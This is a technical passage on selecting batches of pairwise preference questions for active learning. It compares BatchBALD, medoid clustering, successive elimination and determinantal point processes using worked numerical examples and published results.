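200 + 199 + … + 191 = 1,955

of them. Most of these are unfinished batches with few patterns. With 1,000 samples, all ten steps together take about 390 million multiplications, which is the work of scoring 192 complete batches from scratch. An ordinary laptop should need about a second for this, compared with roughly 30 seconds for the whole round in the 2024 experiments.

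It may be possible to skip the reduction. Step-by-step selection from all 500,000 questions takes about 10¹² multiplications, which is slow on a laptop but feasible on a graphics card. Because of diminishing returns, the amount a question adds can only fall as the batch fills up, so its value from an earlier step is an upper limit on its current value. The computer can therefore skip every question whose old value is lower than the best new value found so far.

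Enumerating the patterns is much harder for images. If each image can have one of ten labels, a batch of ten images has 10¹⁰ patterns. Kirsch and colleagues enumerate every pattern for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimate the joint entropy from 10,000 randomly drawn patterns. A batch of comparisons exceeds 10,000 patterns only at the fourteenth question.

The number of belief samples sets another limit. With M equally weighted samples, the uncertainty about which one is right is log₂ M bits, and no set of answers can appear to remove more than that. For M = 1,000 the ceiling is 9.97 bits, just under the ten-bit maximum for ten answers. With four features, ten questions cannot give much more than 8 bits, so the ceiling does no direct harm. But the estimates become less accurate well below the ceiling. If 260 answer patterns are equally likely, each gets only about four of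 the 1,000 samples, and the uneven counts lower the estimated entropy by nearly 0.2 bits on average. This error is small when choosing ten questions, but it grows quickly with batch size. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, argue that the number of samples needed for accurate joint probabilities rises exponentially with batch size.

Hu and Mussmann avoid computing the joint probabilities by making up answers. After choosing the first question, the computer draws an answer to it from the current belief, updates the belief as if a person had given that answer, and scores the remaining questions individually. Because a single made-up answer could be misleading, the computer keeps several versions of the belief, each with its own made-up answers, and adds the question with the best average score across them. Once the batch is full, it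 discards the made-up answers and asks the person the questions.

With enough versions, this average approaches the amount the question adds to the batch. If the score is information about w, the method is another way of doing what BatchBALD does. Hu and Mussmann prefer to score the information an answer gives about the labels of other items, because they care more about accurate predictions than about the weights. They tested the method on eleven datasets of tables, texts and images, and report that it outperformed the other Bayesian batch methods. Their classifier was a Bayesian logistic regression, which is also the standard model of how people answer comparisons.

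The drawback is that ten questions and ten versions of the belief require about a hundred updates, and with the robotics methods each update could mean another run of the sampler. Avoiding such runs was a main reason for asking questions in batches. The versions can run in parallel, but for ten comparisons the table of 1,024 patterns looks easier. Made-up answers become more attractive when the batch is too large for a table.

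### Tests on images with many copies

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To test the effect of redundancy, they made a version called Repeated MNIST, which contains every training image three times, with a little random noise so that the copies are not identical. A neural network began with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and received ten more labels in each round. With top-k selection, the network learned more slowly than with images chosen at random, but the copies did not worsen BatchBALD's results.

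In a further test they varied the number of copies and recorded how many labels the network needed to classify 90% of the test images correctly:

| Extra copies of each image | BatchBALD | Top-k selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 160 |
| 2 | 100 | 280 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 |

When no images are duplicated, top-k selection needs only a fifth more labels than BatchBALD, but with four extra copies of each image it needs three times as many. Top-k scores each image individually, so it selects all the copies of a high-scoring image, and they fill up the batch.

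On ordinary MNIST, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while top-k selection needed 250. BatchBALD did almost as well as choosing one image at a time and was much faster. On EMNIST, which adds letters to the digits for a total of 47 classes, top-k selection was no better than random selection, and BatchBALD beat both. The advantage was smaller on CINIC-10, a large collection of photographs, where reaching 59% accuracy took 1,170 labels with BatchBALD and 1,330 with top-k selection.

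Kirsch and colleagues obtained BatchBALD's results on Repeated MNIST with a very crude belief, represented by only ten dropout samples. The estimated information from a batch therefore could not exceed log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, however many images it contained. Ten samples are evidently enough to recognise a copy, but they may not be enough to tell a good batch from a slightly better one. Kirsch and colleagues list the noise in their estimates as a limitation.

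The robotics pools resemble Repeated MNIST more than ordinary MNIST. They hold 500,000 questions in a space of three to six dimensions, so nearly every question in a well-filled region has close neighbours. If the results carry over from images to comparisons, step-by-step selection should have a large advantage over top-k selection on robot tasks.

Random sampling can also avoid copies. Rubashevskii and colleagues draw the batch at random, giving each image a probability proportional to its score raised to some power. Raising the power moves the draw from nearly uniform towards top-k selection. On MNIST this beat BatchBALD, even when they scored images individually and ignored overlap. Random draws spread over all the images that score reasonably well, so they rarely pick several copies of the same one. A related method adds random noise to the scores. Hu and Mussmann found it less effective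 unless they tuned the amount of noise, which is impractical when every trial uses up labels.

### Near-copies when the answers are noisy

BatchBALD is still in wide use, and *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) describes it as one of the leading algorithms for batches. But Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2024), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, found that it can still choose near-copies when the answers are noisy. They fitted a model to a toy problem with a single input x and two classes, and calculated that BatchBALD would choose x = 1 twice as the next pair to label. They attribute this to the method's failure to separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty due to randomness in the answers, which more data cannot reduce.

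This explanation is debatable, because joint mutual information does subtract the randomness in the answers, leaving only information about the model. A repeated question can provide such information if the errors are independent, and it deserves its place if nothing else in the pool would add more. But the errors are not independent when an image would get the same label every time, or when a person remembers their first answer. The toy problem shows how much BatchBALD relies on the assumption of independent errors, which is a fault in the model of the answers more than in the selection method.

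As a remedy, Ober and colleagues look at predicted probabilities instead of answers. For each question, every sampled w gives a probability p that the person picks the first option. This probability varies between samples only because w is unknown, so the randomness of the answer itself plays no part. They look for the batch whose probabilities have the highest joint entropy. By treating the probabilities as normally distributed, they reduce this to maximising the logarithm of the determinant of a covariance matrix. For two questions the determinant is

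Var(p₁) Var(p₂) − Cov(p₁, p₂)²

For a question and its exact copy, the two variances and the covariance are all equal. The determinant is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the computer will choose almost any other question before a copy. It will also avoid a question with two identical options, because every sample gives it a probability of one half, which makes its variance zero.

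The eight-direction example shows how the two scores differ for a person who is right 80% of the time:

| Two questions | Joint mutual information | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.546 bits | 0.0078 |
| A and A′ | 0.522 bits | 0.0052 |
| A asked twice | 0.461 bits | 0 |

Replacing B with A′ reduces the joint information by 4% but the determinant by a third. If the person never made errors, the same replacement would reduce the joint information by 13% and the determinant again by a third. The determinant therefore penalises overlap equally whether or not the person is reliable. This is an advantage if people tend to repeat their errors, but if their errors are independent, the penalty is too strong because it rules out repeats that would be worth asking.

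The determinant is also quick to calculate because it doesn't involve patterns of answers. The work of choosing a batch grows with the square of the batch size instead of exponentially. Ober and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with batches of 1, 10 and 50 images. Their method was clearly faster for the larger batches and reached higher accuracy. It was also slightly ahead when choosing one image at a time, where there is no overlap to avoid, so some of its advantage must come from scoring single images differently. The experiment does not separate this from the benefit of avoiding near-copies. For ten comparisons there are only 1,024 patterns, so the gain in speed would matter little, and the choice between the two scores depends mainly on whether people repeat their errors.

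## Clustering the candidates and asking the medoids

Joint mutual information and the determinant both measure overlap by comparing what the sampled weight vectors predict for each question. Medoid selection instead assumes that two questions overlap if their ψ vectors are close together. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed it in 2018 to stop top-k selection from filling a batch with near-copies. The computer starts from the reduced set, the N questions with the highest individual scores, and divides their ψ vectors into k clusters by Euclidean distance. It then asks the medoid of each cluster, which is the question with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster.

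### Seven questions

Suppose the reduced set contains seven questions with two features, and the batch holds three. The positions and scores below are made up, so the resulting batches come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

| Question | ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1.0, 0) | 0.95 |
| b | (1.3, 0) | 0.94 |
| c | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.96 |
| d | (0, 2.0) | 0.80 |
| e | (0, 2.2) | 0.70 |
| g | (0, 2.5) | 0.75 |
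| f | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.60 |

Top-k selection picks c, a and b, which all lie within 0.3 of each other. Medoid selection finds three clusters: a, b and c; d, e and g; and f by itself. In the first cluster, c has a total distance of 0.37 to the other two, compared with 0.44 for a and 0.52 for b. In the second, e is in the middle. The batch is therefore c, e and f.

The medoid batch has a lower total score, 2.26 against 2.85. If the scores are bits of information, it still provides more information overall when the top-k batch's redundancy exceeds its own by more than 0.59 bits. That is very likely here, because a score near one bit means that the person answers very consistently, so once they have answered c, their answers to a and b add little.

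The choice of e is harder to defend, because it has the lowest score in its cluster. The medoid is the most central question, but not necessarily the most informative. Taking the highest-scoring question from each cluster would give c, d and f, with a total score of 2.36 and still no near-copies. Successive elimination selects the same batch. The loss from using medoids may be small in practice. The reduced set in the experiments was the top 0.04% of the pool, so the scores within a cluster probably differed much less than they do here.

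### How the computer finds the medoids

The k-medoids problem is to choose a set S of k questions from the reduced set that minimises the total distance from every question to its nearest medoid:

total distance = Σᵢ min { ‖ψᵢ − ψₘ‖ : m in S }

The total for c, e and f is 0.87. With seven questions there are only 35 possible sets of three, so a computer could check them all. Choosing ten from 200 gives 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible sets, the same number that makes the exact joint search infeasible, and the k-medoids problem is NP-hard too.

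The usual remedy is Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), a local search that Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw published in 1987. *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (Schubert and Rousseeuw, 2020) describes its two phases, BUILD and SWAP.

BUILD chooses the starting medoids one at a time. It first picks the question with the smallest total distance to all the others, which in the example is d, at 10.07. It then repeatedly adds the question that reduces the total most. Adding c reduces it to 3.61 and adding f reduces it to 1.07, so the starting medoids are d, c and f.

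SWAP then evaluates every exchange of a medoid for a non-medoid question, 3 × 4 = 12 exchanges here. It makes the one that lowers the total most, then repeats the process. Replacing d with e lowers the total from 1.07 to 0.87, after which no exchange lowers it further and the search stops. SWAP can miss the best set because it stops at any set that only two simultaneous exchanges would improve.

A simpler version of the algorithm works like k-means. It assigns every question to the nearest medoid, finds the new medoid of each cluster, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Schubert and Rousseeuw warn that it easily gets stuck, because a new medoid has to represent its whole current cluster. This happens with the seven questions if the search starts from b, c and d. Question f joins the cluster of d, whose medoid then becomes e. The medoids are now b, c and e, and neither step changes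 them again. The total distance is 3.16, nearly four times the best value, and two of the three questions are near-copies. SWAP would reach the best set with a single exchange, replacing b with f. Bıyık and Sadigh cite both the 1987 work and a short programming recipe for k-medoids, but they don't specify in their description of the rule which version they ran.

### What the search costs, and the faster versions

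PAM takes very little computation on a reduced set. For 200 questions, there are 19,900 pairwise distances to compute. With ten medoids, a round of SWAP has 10 × 190 = 1,900 possible exchanges, and checking them all against the other questions takes about 361,000 small steps. Schubert and Rousseeuw usually saw fewer than k rounds. In the 2018 timings, medoid selection took at most 0.3 seconds per question longer than top-k selection, and in Lunar Lander the two took the same time.

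Most of the later versions aim at much larger problems. Schubert and Rousseeuw noticed that removing a medoid only affects the questions assigned to it. Their FastPAM uses this to work out, in a single pass, what would happen if a new question replaced each of the k medoids in turn. This makes a round about k times faster and leads to the same medoids. FasterPAM also makes a swap as soon as it finds one that improves the result, without looking for the best one, so it can end with a different set of similar quality. Schubert and Rousseeuw measured speed-ups over the original SWAP of 458 times on data with 100 clusters and 1,191 times on data with 200.

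Even these versions need the distance between every pair of points, or about 125 billion distances for the whole pool of 500,000 questions. An older method, CLARA, runs PAM on small random samples, with a suggested size of 40 + 2k points, or 60 for a batch of ten, but only the sampled points can become medoids. *OneBatchPAM* (de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) keeps every point as a possible medoid but judges each exchange by its effect on one random sample. The paper proves that a sample whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of points is enough, with high probability, to find the same medoids as FasterPAM. With a sample of 1,000, the pool would require 500 million distances.

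However, a batch method has little reason to cluster the whole pool. Clustering doesn't use the scores, so most of the medoids would be questions of ordinary quality. The faster algorithms would be useful if the reduced set had many thousands of questions.

When the distances obey the triangle inequality, as Euclidean distances do, the swap method finds medoids whose total distance is at most five times the smallest possible. De Mathelin and colleagues add that the error in practice is often below 2%. These figures concern only distance, so a set of medoids can have the smallest possible total and still give little information about w.

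### Why the centre has to be a real question

The better-known k-means algorithm represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members. Bıyık and Sadigh rejected k-means because a centroid need not belong to the reduced set and may therefore have a low score. In 2024 Bıyık and colleagues added that there may be no pair of trajectories with the centroid's ψ, and they consider this the more important reason.

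In the example, the centroid of d, e and g is (0, 2.23). None of the seven questions is at that point, so the computer would have no pair of trajectories to show. It could search for one, but none might exist. For example, if one feature counted the complete flips of a tossed object, the average difference over several pairs of tosses could be half a flip, which no single pair could match.

A centroid can also score zero, even when every question in its cluster is excellent. Swapping the two options of question c changes its ψ from (1.1, 0.1) to (−1.1, −0.1), but both versions are the same excellent question. If these two vectors formed a cluster, the centroid would be (0, 0), the worst possible question, because its two options are identical under the model and the person could only guess.

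One could instead run k-means and then ask the real question nearest to each centroid. For d, e and g that would again be e. But k-means minimises squared distances, so a few remote questions move a centroid further than they would move a medoid. It also needs coordinates to average, whereas k-medoids needs only a distance between each pair of questions, which matters if Euclidean distance turns out to be the wrong measure.

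### Keeping only the boundary

Medoids lie in the middle of their clusters, so they are closer together than they could be. Boundary medoid selection is meant to spread them out. The computer first finds the convex hull of the reduced set, the smallest convex shape that contains all the ψ vectors. With two features, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The computer then discards every question inside the hull, clusters those on the boundary and asks the medoids. In the papers' drawing of 16 questions, seven are on the boundary and five of them form the batch.

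In the example, the rubber band runs through a, b, f, g, e and d. Only c is inside, so the first step discards the best question. The clusters are then a and b; d, e and g; and f. Either a or b could be the medoid of their cluster, because each is equally far from the other, so the program has to break the tie. If it does so by score, the batch is a, e and f.

| Rule | Batch | Total score | Average distance between questions |
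|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | c, a, b | 2.85 | 0.22 |
| Medoids | c, e, f | 2.26 | 2.56 |
| Boundary medoids | a, e, f | 2.25 | 2.62 |

Here the boundary rule raises the average distance by only about 2% and lowers the total score by only 0.01. The loss in score can be larger, because the rule would have discarded c even if c had been far better than a and b.

Whether the hull helps depends on where the good questions are. A corner of the hull is a question for which some weight vector gives a larger reward gap, w·ψ, than for any other question in the set, so some possible person would find it the easiest to answer. Mutual information also favours easy questions, as long as the computer can't predict the answer. The hull should therefore help when high-scoring questions have long ψ vectors, because it mainly removes short ones. This is a deduction from the geometry, but it agrees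 with the simulations, in which the boundary rule usually did better than plain medoids. With volume removal or plain entropy, the hull could do harm, because the highest scores can belong to questions whose options are nearly identical, and these have ψ near zero, well inside the hull. In the papers' drawing, top-k selection takes its five questions from the centre, and the hull would remove these first.

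The number of features also matters. With two features, the hull of 200 questions may have very few corners. If the reduced set filled a triangle with a question at each corner, almost all the questions would lie inside, and fewer than ten might be left to ask. With more features, a larger share of the questions is near the surface. In a ball, the outer tenth of the radius holds 19% of the volume in two dimensions, 34% in four and 47% in six. Bıyık and colleagues note that when there are enough features relative to k, most clusters will have members on the boundary, so the restriction rarely removes a whole cluster.

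With many more features, the restriction has no effect. If there are at least 199 features, 200 questions in general position are all corners of their hull, so the first step discards none of them and boundary medoid selection becomes plain medoid selection. This would happen with features taken from a neural network, which can number in the thousands.

Computing the hull gets harder too. In six dimensions, a hull with 200 corners can have more than a million faces in the worst case, although a computer can avoid listing them by solving a small linear program for each question. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) warn in *APReL*, which describes their software library for preference learning, that finding the boundary efficiently may not always be possible and that the method requires questions with positions in a Euclidean space. Plain medoids can use any distance the programmer supplies.

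### What Euclidean distance misses

Both medoid rules assume that the distance between two questions' ψ vectors shows how different the questions are, which is reasonable for near-copies but not for many other pairs.

One problem is that the clusters depend on the units of the features. Suppose someone records the first feature in tens of metres instead of metres. The first coordinate of every ψ shrinks by a factor of ten, and the matching weight grows by the same factor. If the belief is rescaled to match, the answer probabilities and question scores stay the same. But question f moves to (0.25, 2.5), close to g, and the best medoids are now a, either d or e, and either f or g. The best question, c, is no longer in the batch, although nothing about the person or the robot has changed. Driving features mix distances, speeds and angles, so the programmer has to choose a scale for each. The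 usual choice is to give all features the same range, which amounts to guessing that they matter about equally.

Euclidean distance also counts length as a difference. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 0) are 3 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.41 apart. Yet (1, 0) and (4, 0) both test whether the person wants more or less of the first feature, and someone who never errs would answer them identically. The vector (0, 1) tests the second feature. In the 2024 simulations, the users never erred, so their answers depended only on the direction of ψ. Length matters for real people, who answer more reliably when the gap between the options is larger, but a longer vector in the same direction still tests the same preference.

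The most serious problem is that k-medoids treats a question as a very different one when its two options are swapped. The swap turns ψ into −ψ and leaves the information in the answer unchanged, but the distance between the two vectors is twice the length of ψ. The error is therefore largest for the longest vectors. Suppose the reduced set also contains c with its options swapped, at (−1.1, −0.1), and the batch has room for four. The best medoids are then c, e, f and the swapped version of c, so the person answers the same question twice.

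This could happen often if the program draws both trajectories of each pair at random, because it is then as likely to draw A and then B as B and then A. The pool should then contain about as many questions near −ψ as near ψ, and so should the reduced set. In the worst case, a batch of ten would consist of five questions and five near-copies with the options reversed. This, too, is a deduction from how the pool is made, not a reported finding. The 2018 and 2024 papers specify plain Euclidean distance and describe no step in the selection rules that merges mirror images. They don't specify whether the released code does so before clustering.

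One fix is to reverse some of the questions so that the first coordinate of ψ is always positive. This mostly works, but it separates some near-copies. For example, (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are almost the same question, but reversing the second gives (0.01, −1), which is far from the first. A safer fix is to keep the vectors as they are and define the distance as the smaller of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ and ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖. The k-medoids algorithm can use this distance without any other change, but the hull method can't because it needs the vectors' positions.

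How much two answers overlap depends on the belief, but even the corrected distance does not. To take the belief into account, the computer could use the probabilities it already has for each question, which give the chance of the first option under each of the 1,000 sampled weight vectors. It could define the distance between two questions as 1 minus the absolute correlation between their lists of probabilities. In the eight-direction example, A and its mirror image would then be at distance 0, A and A′ at 0.4, and A and B at 1. If only directions 1, 3, 5 and 7 were possible, A and A′ would also be at distance 1, as they should be, because their answers would be independent. This distance does not depend on units or, for a person who never errs, on length. For 200 questions it takes about 20 million multiplications, a small fraction of the work of scoring the pool. The suggestion follows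 from the definitions, and only an experiment could show how much it improves the batches.

### Dense regions and the size of the reduced set

The k-medoids objective adds up distances over all the questions, so a region with many questions gets more medoids. Suppose the reduced set contains a dozen copies each of a, b and c, and one each of the others. Leaving f without its own medoid now adds less to the total distance than using a single medoid for all the copies of a, b and c. The best three medoids are b, e, and either a or c, which puts two near-copies in the batch. Clustering can therefore still choose redundant questions when the pool is uneven. The robot pools come from random actions, and how often random actions produce a certain ψ is unrelated to what the computer needs to learn. A medoid is by definition a typical member of its cluster, so clustering uses a measure of typicality,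 although Bıyık and Sadigh had said they couldn't use one.

The scores affect the batch only by determining which questions enter the reduced set. The size of that set, N, therefore sets the balance between information and diversity. If N equals k, every question in the set is its own medoid and the method is the same as top-k selection, while the scores have no effect if N equals the size of the pool. The experiments used N = 20k, so clusters had 20 members on average.

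The seven questions show how much N can matter. The table lists the best three medoids when the reduced set contains only the N highest-scoring questions.

| N | Question added | Batch of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | a, b, c |
| 4 | d | b, d, and a or c |
| 5 | g | c, d, g |
| 6 | e | c, g, and d or e |
| 7 | f | c, e, f |

Every increase in N changes the batch or creates a new tie. With N = 4, a tie-break may leave the best question out of the batch. With N = 7, the weakest question enters the set and joins the batch only because it is far from the others. The clusters would be the same whether its score was 0.60 or 0.06.

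The right balance also depends on how reliable the person is, and a fixed N cannot adapt to that. If the person never errs, repeating an earlier question adds nothing, so almost any other question is a better choice. But if they are right 80% of the time, repeating the best question still adds about 0.18 bits, or two thirds of what it added the first time. A distant question that shares no information with the first is then worth choosing only if it scores higher than that. Medoid selection would choose the distant question in either case.

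## Rules that weigh information against difference: successive elimination and determinantal point processes

In medoid selection, the scores decide only which questions enter the reduced set. Two other rules keep using the scores while making the batch varied. Successive elimination compares questions in pairs and needs no settings beyond those of the medoid rules. A determinantal point process (DPP) gives every possible batch a probability that rises with both the scores of its questions and their variety.

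### Successive elimination

Bıyık and Sadigh proposed successive elimination in 2018. The computer finds the two questions in the reduced set whose ψ vectors are closest together and drops the one with the lower score. It repeats this until k questions remain.

On the seven questions used to illustrate the medoid rules, with k = 3, the computer drops four questions:

| Closest pair | Distance | Question dropped | Questions left |
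|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.14 | a (0.95 against 0.96) | b, c, d, e, f, g |
| d and e | 0.20 | e (0.70 against 0.80) | b, c, d, f, g |
| b and c | 0.22 | b (0.94 against 0.96) | c, d, f, g |
| d and g | 0.50 | g (0.75 against 0.80) | c, d, f |

The batch is c, d and f, whereas medoid selection chose c, e and f.

Successive elimination takes little computation. Dropping a question does not change the distances between the others, so the computer can sort the 19,900 distances of a 200-question set once and work down the list, skipping any pair that has already lost a member. Crowded regions also do not distort its result. A dozen copies each of a, b and c would put two of the three medoids in that corner, but successive elimination would first remove the extra copies, which are at distance zero, and then continue as in the table.

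Only the order of the scores matters, so volume removal and entropy, which rank two-option questions in the same order, lead to the same batch. The drawback is that a question far from all the others stays in the batch however low its score. Question f is at least 2.5 away from every other question, so it would stay even if its score were 0.06. As with medoids, the only safeguard against low-scoring outliers is the size of the reduced set, N. If the set held only the five or six best questions, f would not be in it and the batch would be c, d and g.

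The eliminations can also leave gaps. Suppose five questions lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 10 and 11.5, with scores that rise from left to right, and the batch has room for three. The rule removes the question at 0 in favor of the one at 1, then the question at 1 in favor of the one at 2.1, which leaves a batch of 2.1, 10 and 11.5. Two of these questions are only 1.5 apart, while the discarded question at 0 is 2.1 from the nearest one kept.

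### Max-sum diversification

Bıyık and Sadigh describe the aim of their diversity rules as choosing the k questions with the largest average distance between them. They identify this with max-sum diversification, a problem that computer scientists know to be NP-hard. Borodin, Lee and Ye (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, define the problem as choosing a set S of fixed size that maximises

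f(S) + λ × (sum of the distances between all pairs in S)

where f(S) is the value of the set and λ sets how much distance counts. Earlier researchers had used this objective to vary the results of a web search, with f measuring how relevant the results were to the query. Without f, the problem is known as max-sum dispersion.

The standard objective can already include a mutual information value for every question, because f(S) can be the sum of these scores. Bıyık and colleagues write that having such values makes their problem different from the standard one, but the new part of successive elimination is its procedure, which combines scores and distances without a λ.

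The procedure also does not solve the max-sum problem. In the seven-question example, no value of λ makes c, d and f the best batch, since a, b and g beats it for every λ below 0.16 and a, f and g beats it for every λ above 0.11. This does not count against successive elimination, because maximizing a sum of distances does little to keep near-copies out of a batch. At λ = 0.1 the best batch is a, b and g, even though a and b are only 0.3 apart. Their long distances from g make up for the short distance between them.

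*GIST* (2024) studies a related objective that rewards the smallest distance in the set instead of the sum of distances. With f as the sum of scores and λ = 0.3, the best batch is questions c, f and g, which has no near-copies. Successive elimination is closer to this objective than to the one using the sum, because each step removes one question from the closest pair, so the smallest distance never falls. In the example it rises from 0.14 to 2.20.

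For the max-sum objective, a greedy algorithm by Borodin and colleagues always reaches at least half of the best possible value, provided that f has diminishing returns and never falls when the set grows. *Improved Approximation Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Search-Diversification Problems* (2022) concludes that guaranteeing more than half would take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of items. Joint mutual information meets both conditions, but it already accounts for overlap between answers, so adding distances to it would penalise the same overlap twice.

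### A probability for every batch

Bıyık and Sadigh noticed that successive elimination resembles a Matérn process, a statistical model that scatters points at random and then removes any that lie too close to others. They suggested that DPPs, which also produce spread-out points, might suit batches. They pursued this idea with two colleagues in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019).

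DPPs come from quantum physics, where they describe particles that repel each other. To apply one to questions, the computer builds a square table of numbers, the matrix L, with a row and a column for each question. The diagonal entry L_ii measures how good question i is, and the entry L_ij grows with the similarity of questions i and j. For any set A of questions, L_A is the smaller matrix that keeps only their rows and columns. The probability of drawing A is proportional to its determinant:

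P(A) ∝ det L_A

An ordinary DPP can draw sets of any size. The batch methods use a version called a k-DPP, which allows only sets of k questions.

For two questions, the determinant is

L_ii L_jj − L_ij²

The first term rewards quality and the second penalises similarity. Suppose each diagonal entry is the square of a question's score, and each off-diagonal entry is the product of two questions' scores and the similarity between the questions, from 0 to 1. Questions a and c have scores of 0.95 and 0.96. If their similarity is 0.96, then L_ac is 0.876 and the determinant is 0.903 × 0.922 − 0.876² = 0.065. Question d scores only 0.80, but its similarity to c is practically zero, so the determinant for c and d is 0.922 × 0.640 = 0.590. The DPP is about nine times as likely to draw c and d as to draw a and c.

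The determinant can also be understood geometrically by representing each question as an arrow. The arrow's length is the question's score, and the more similar two questions are, the smaller the angle between their arrows. For two questions, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows span. The arrows for a and c are long but only 16 degrees apart, so their parallelogram is thin, while the arrows for c and d are at right angles. For ten questions, the determinant is the square of a ten-dimensional volume. A set that contains a question and an exact copy of it has zero volume, so its probability is zero.

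### The kernel and its three settings

Bıyık and colleagues build the matrix L, the kernel of the DPP, from the scores q and the ψ vectors:

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) S_ij q_j^(γ/α)

S_ij = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

S is a Gaussian similarity, which is 1 for identical questions and falls towards zero as they move apart. The setting σ controls how fast it falls. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so questions several σ apart count as unrelated, and moving them further apart makes almost no difference. Under the max-sum objective, by contrast, a very long distance can make up for including a near-copy.

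In the general version of the method, the probability of a set is proportional to its determinant raised to the power α. Multiplying this out separates the two aims:

P(A) ∝ (product of the scores in A)^(2γ) × (det S_A)^α

Raising γ gives more weight to the scores, and raising α gives more weight to variety. If one set is twice as likely as another because its questions differ more, doubling α makes it four times as likely. Setting γ to 0 removes the influence of the scores within the reduced set, and setting α to 0 removes the influence of variety.

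### Why the most probable batch and not a random one

A DPP is a probability distribution over batches. In the preference experiments, Bıyık and colleagues look for its mode, the batch with the highest probability, rather than drawing a batch at random. With suitable settings, the mode is both varied and informative, whereas a random draw only tends to be.

That tendency can be weak, as the seven questions show. With γ = α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the most probable batch is c, d and f, but only 6% of random draws produce it. About 45% of draws contain one question from each of the three clusters, compared with 26% when three questions are picked uniformly at random. The remaining draws contain at least two questions from the same cluster.

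The other reason to use the approximate mode is speed. Exact sampling requires a full decomposition of L, which is slow for large collections. Approximate sampling starts from a set close to the mode and then makes many random swaps, so using the starting set itself avoids the swaps. In a test on 1,000 artificial points, where a small neural network had to learn which points lay between two curves, Bıyık and colleagues found that random draws and approximate modes led to very similar accuracy, but the mode was faster. For a reduced set of 200 questions, either should be quick.

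Using the mode also removes one setting, because the mode depends on α and γ only through the ratio γ/α. One can therefore set α to 1 and adjust the balance with γ alone. Bıyık and colleagues write that α becomes irrelevant, because raising every determinant to the same power does not change which one is largest. This is true for a fixed kernel, but α also appears inside the kernel.

### Finding the most probable batch

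Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard. Each question's contribution depends on all the others in the batch, so an algorithm cannot choose the questions separately.

The usual approximation is greedy in the step-by-step sense. It starts with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly adds the one that multiplies the determinant by the largest factor. That factor is the question's diagonal entry, reduced by its overlap with the questions already chosen.

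With the settings above, the first choice in the example is c. The factors for the rest are then 0.64 for d, 0.56 for g, 0.49 for e, 0.36 for f, 0.16 for b and 0.07 for a, so d comes next. Because g is fairly similar to d, its factor falls to 0.356, while that of f stays at 0.360. The batch is therefore c, d and f, the same as with successive elimination, but g would replace f if the score of f were 0.59 instead of 0.60. Under this rule, being far from everything else makes up for a low score only to some extent.

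The settings can change the batch completely:

| γ | σ | Batch chosen step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | c, a, b |
| 1 | 0.5 | c, d, f |
| 1 | 2 | c, g, f |
| 2 | 0.5 | c, d, g |
| 4 | 0.5 | c, d, b |
| 8 | 0.5 | c, b, a |

The rule reduces to top-k selection if σ is very small, because even near-copies then count as unrelated, or if γ is very large, because the scores then outweigh any similarity.

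The greedy method can miss the mode. At γ = 2 and σ = 0.5 it returns c, d and g, with a determinant of 0.070, but a, b and d have a determinant of 0.079. Once c is in the batch, a and b are too similar to c to be worth adding.

In general, the greedy method's determinant may be smaller than the best one by a factor of k^O(k), or k raised to some constant multiple of k. Bıyık and colleagues also developed a method with a better guarantee, a factor of e^k. For ten questions that is about 22,000, but the determinant is a product of ten contributions, so the loss is a factor of e, or about 2.7, per question. Other researchers have proved that approximating the mode within a factor of 2^(ck) is also hard, for some constant c above zero. A loss that grows exponentially with k is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

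The method with the better guarantee first allows fractions of questions. Each question i gets a weight vᵢ of zero or more, and the weights add up to k. The computer then maximises

log Σ (det L_A × product of the weights in A)

where the sum runs over all sets of k questions. This function has no misleading local peaks, so a gradual climb can find its maximum. An earlier method by Aleksandar Nikolov then drew a set at random according to the weights. The average determinant of such draws meets the e^k guarantee, but the chance that a single draw does so can be exponentially small, and removing the element of chance takes a lot of computation. Bıyık and colleagues instead put the question with the largest weight into the batch, update the DPP to take that choice as given, and solve the problem again for the remaining k − 1 places. They prove that each round loses at most a factor of e.

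They compared this rounding method with the greedy one on sets of 200 random points in a square, all with equal scores, and repeated each comparison 100 times. The rounding method found an equal or better batch in 93% of the runs with k = 3 and in 97% of those with k = 20. These figures include ties, so we can't tell from them how often it found a strictly better batch. The rounding method also takes much more work, because every step of the climb requires a sample from a DPP, so Bıyık and colleagues used the greedy method in their own experiments.

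### What each rule has to be told

Apart from the batch size, successive elimination needs only N and a distance. The DPP also needs γ and σ, and its kernel depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score multiplies the determinant of every batch of k by the same amount, so it has no effect. But two measures that rank the questions identically can lead to different batches if the ratios between their scores differ. A γ that suits volume removal may therefore not suit mutual information.

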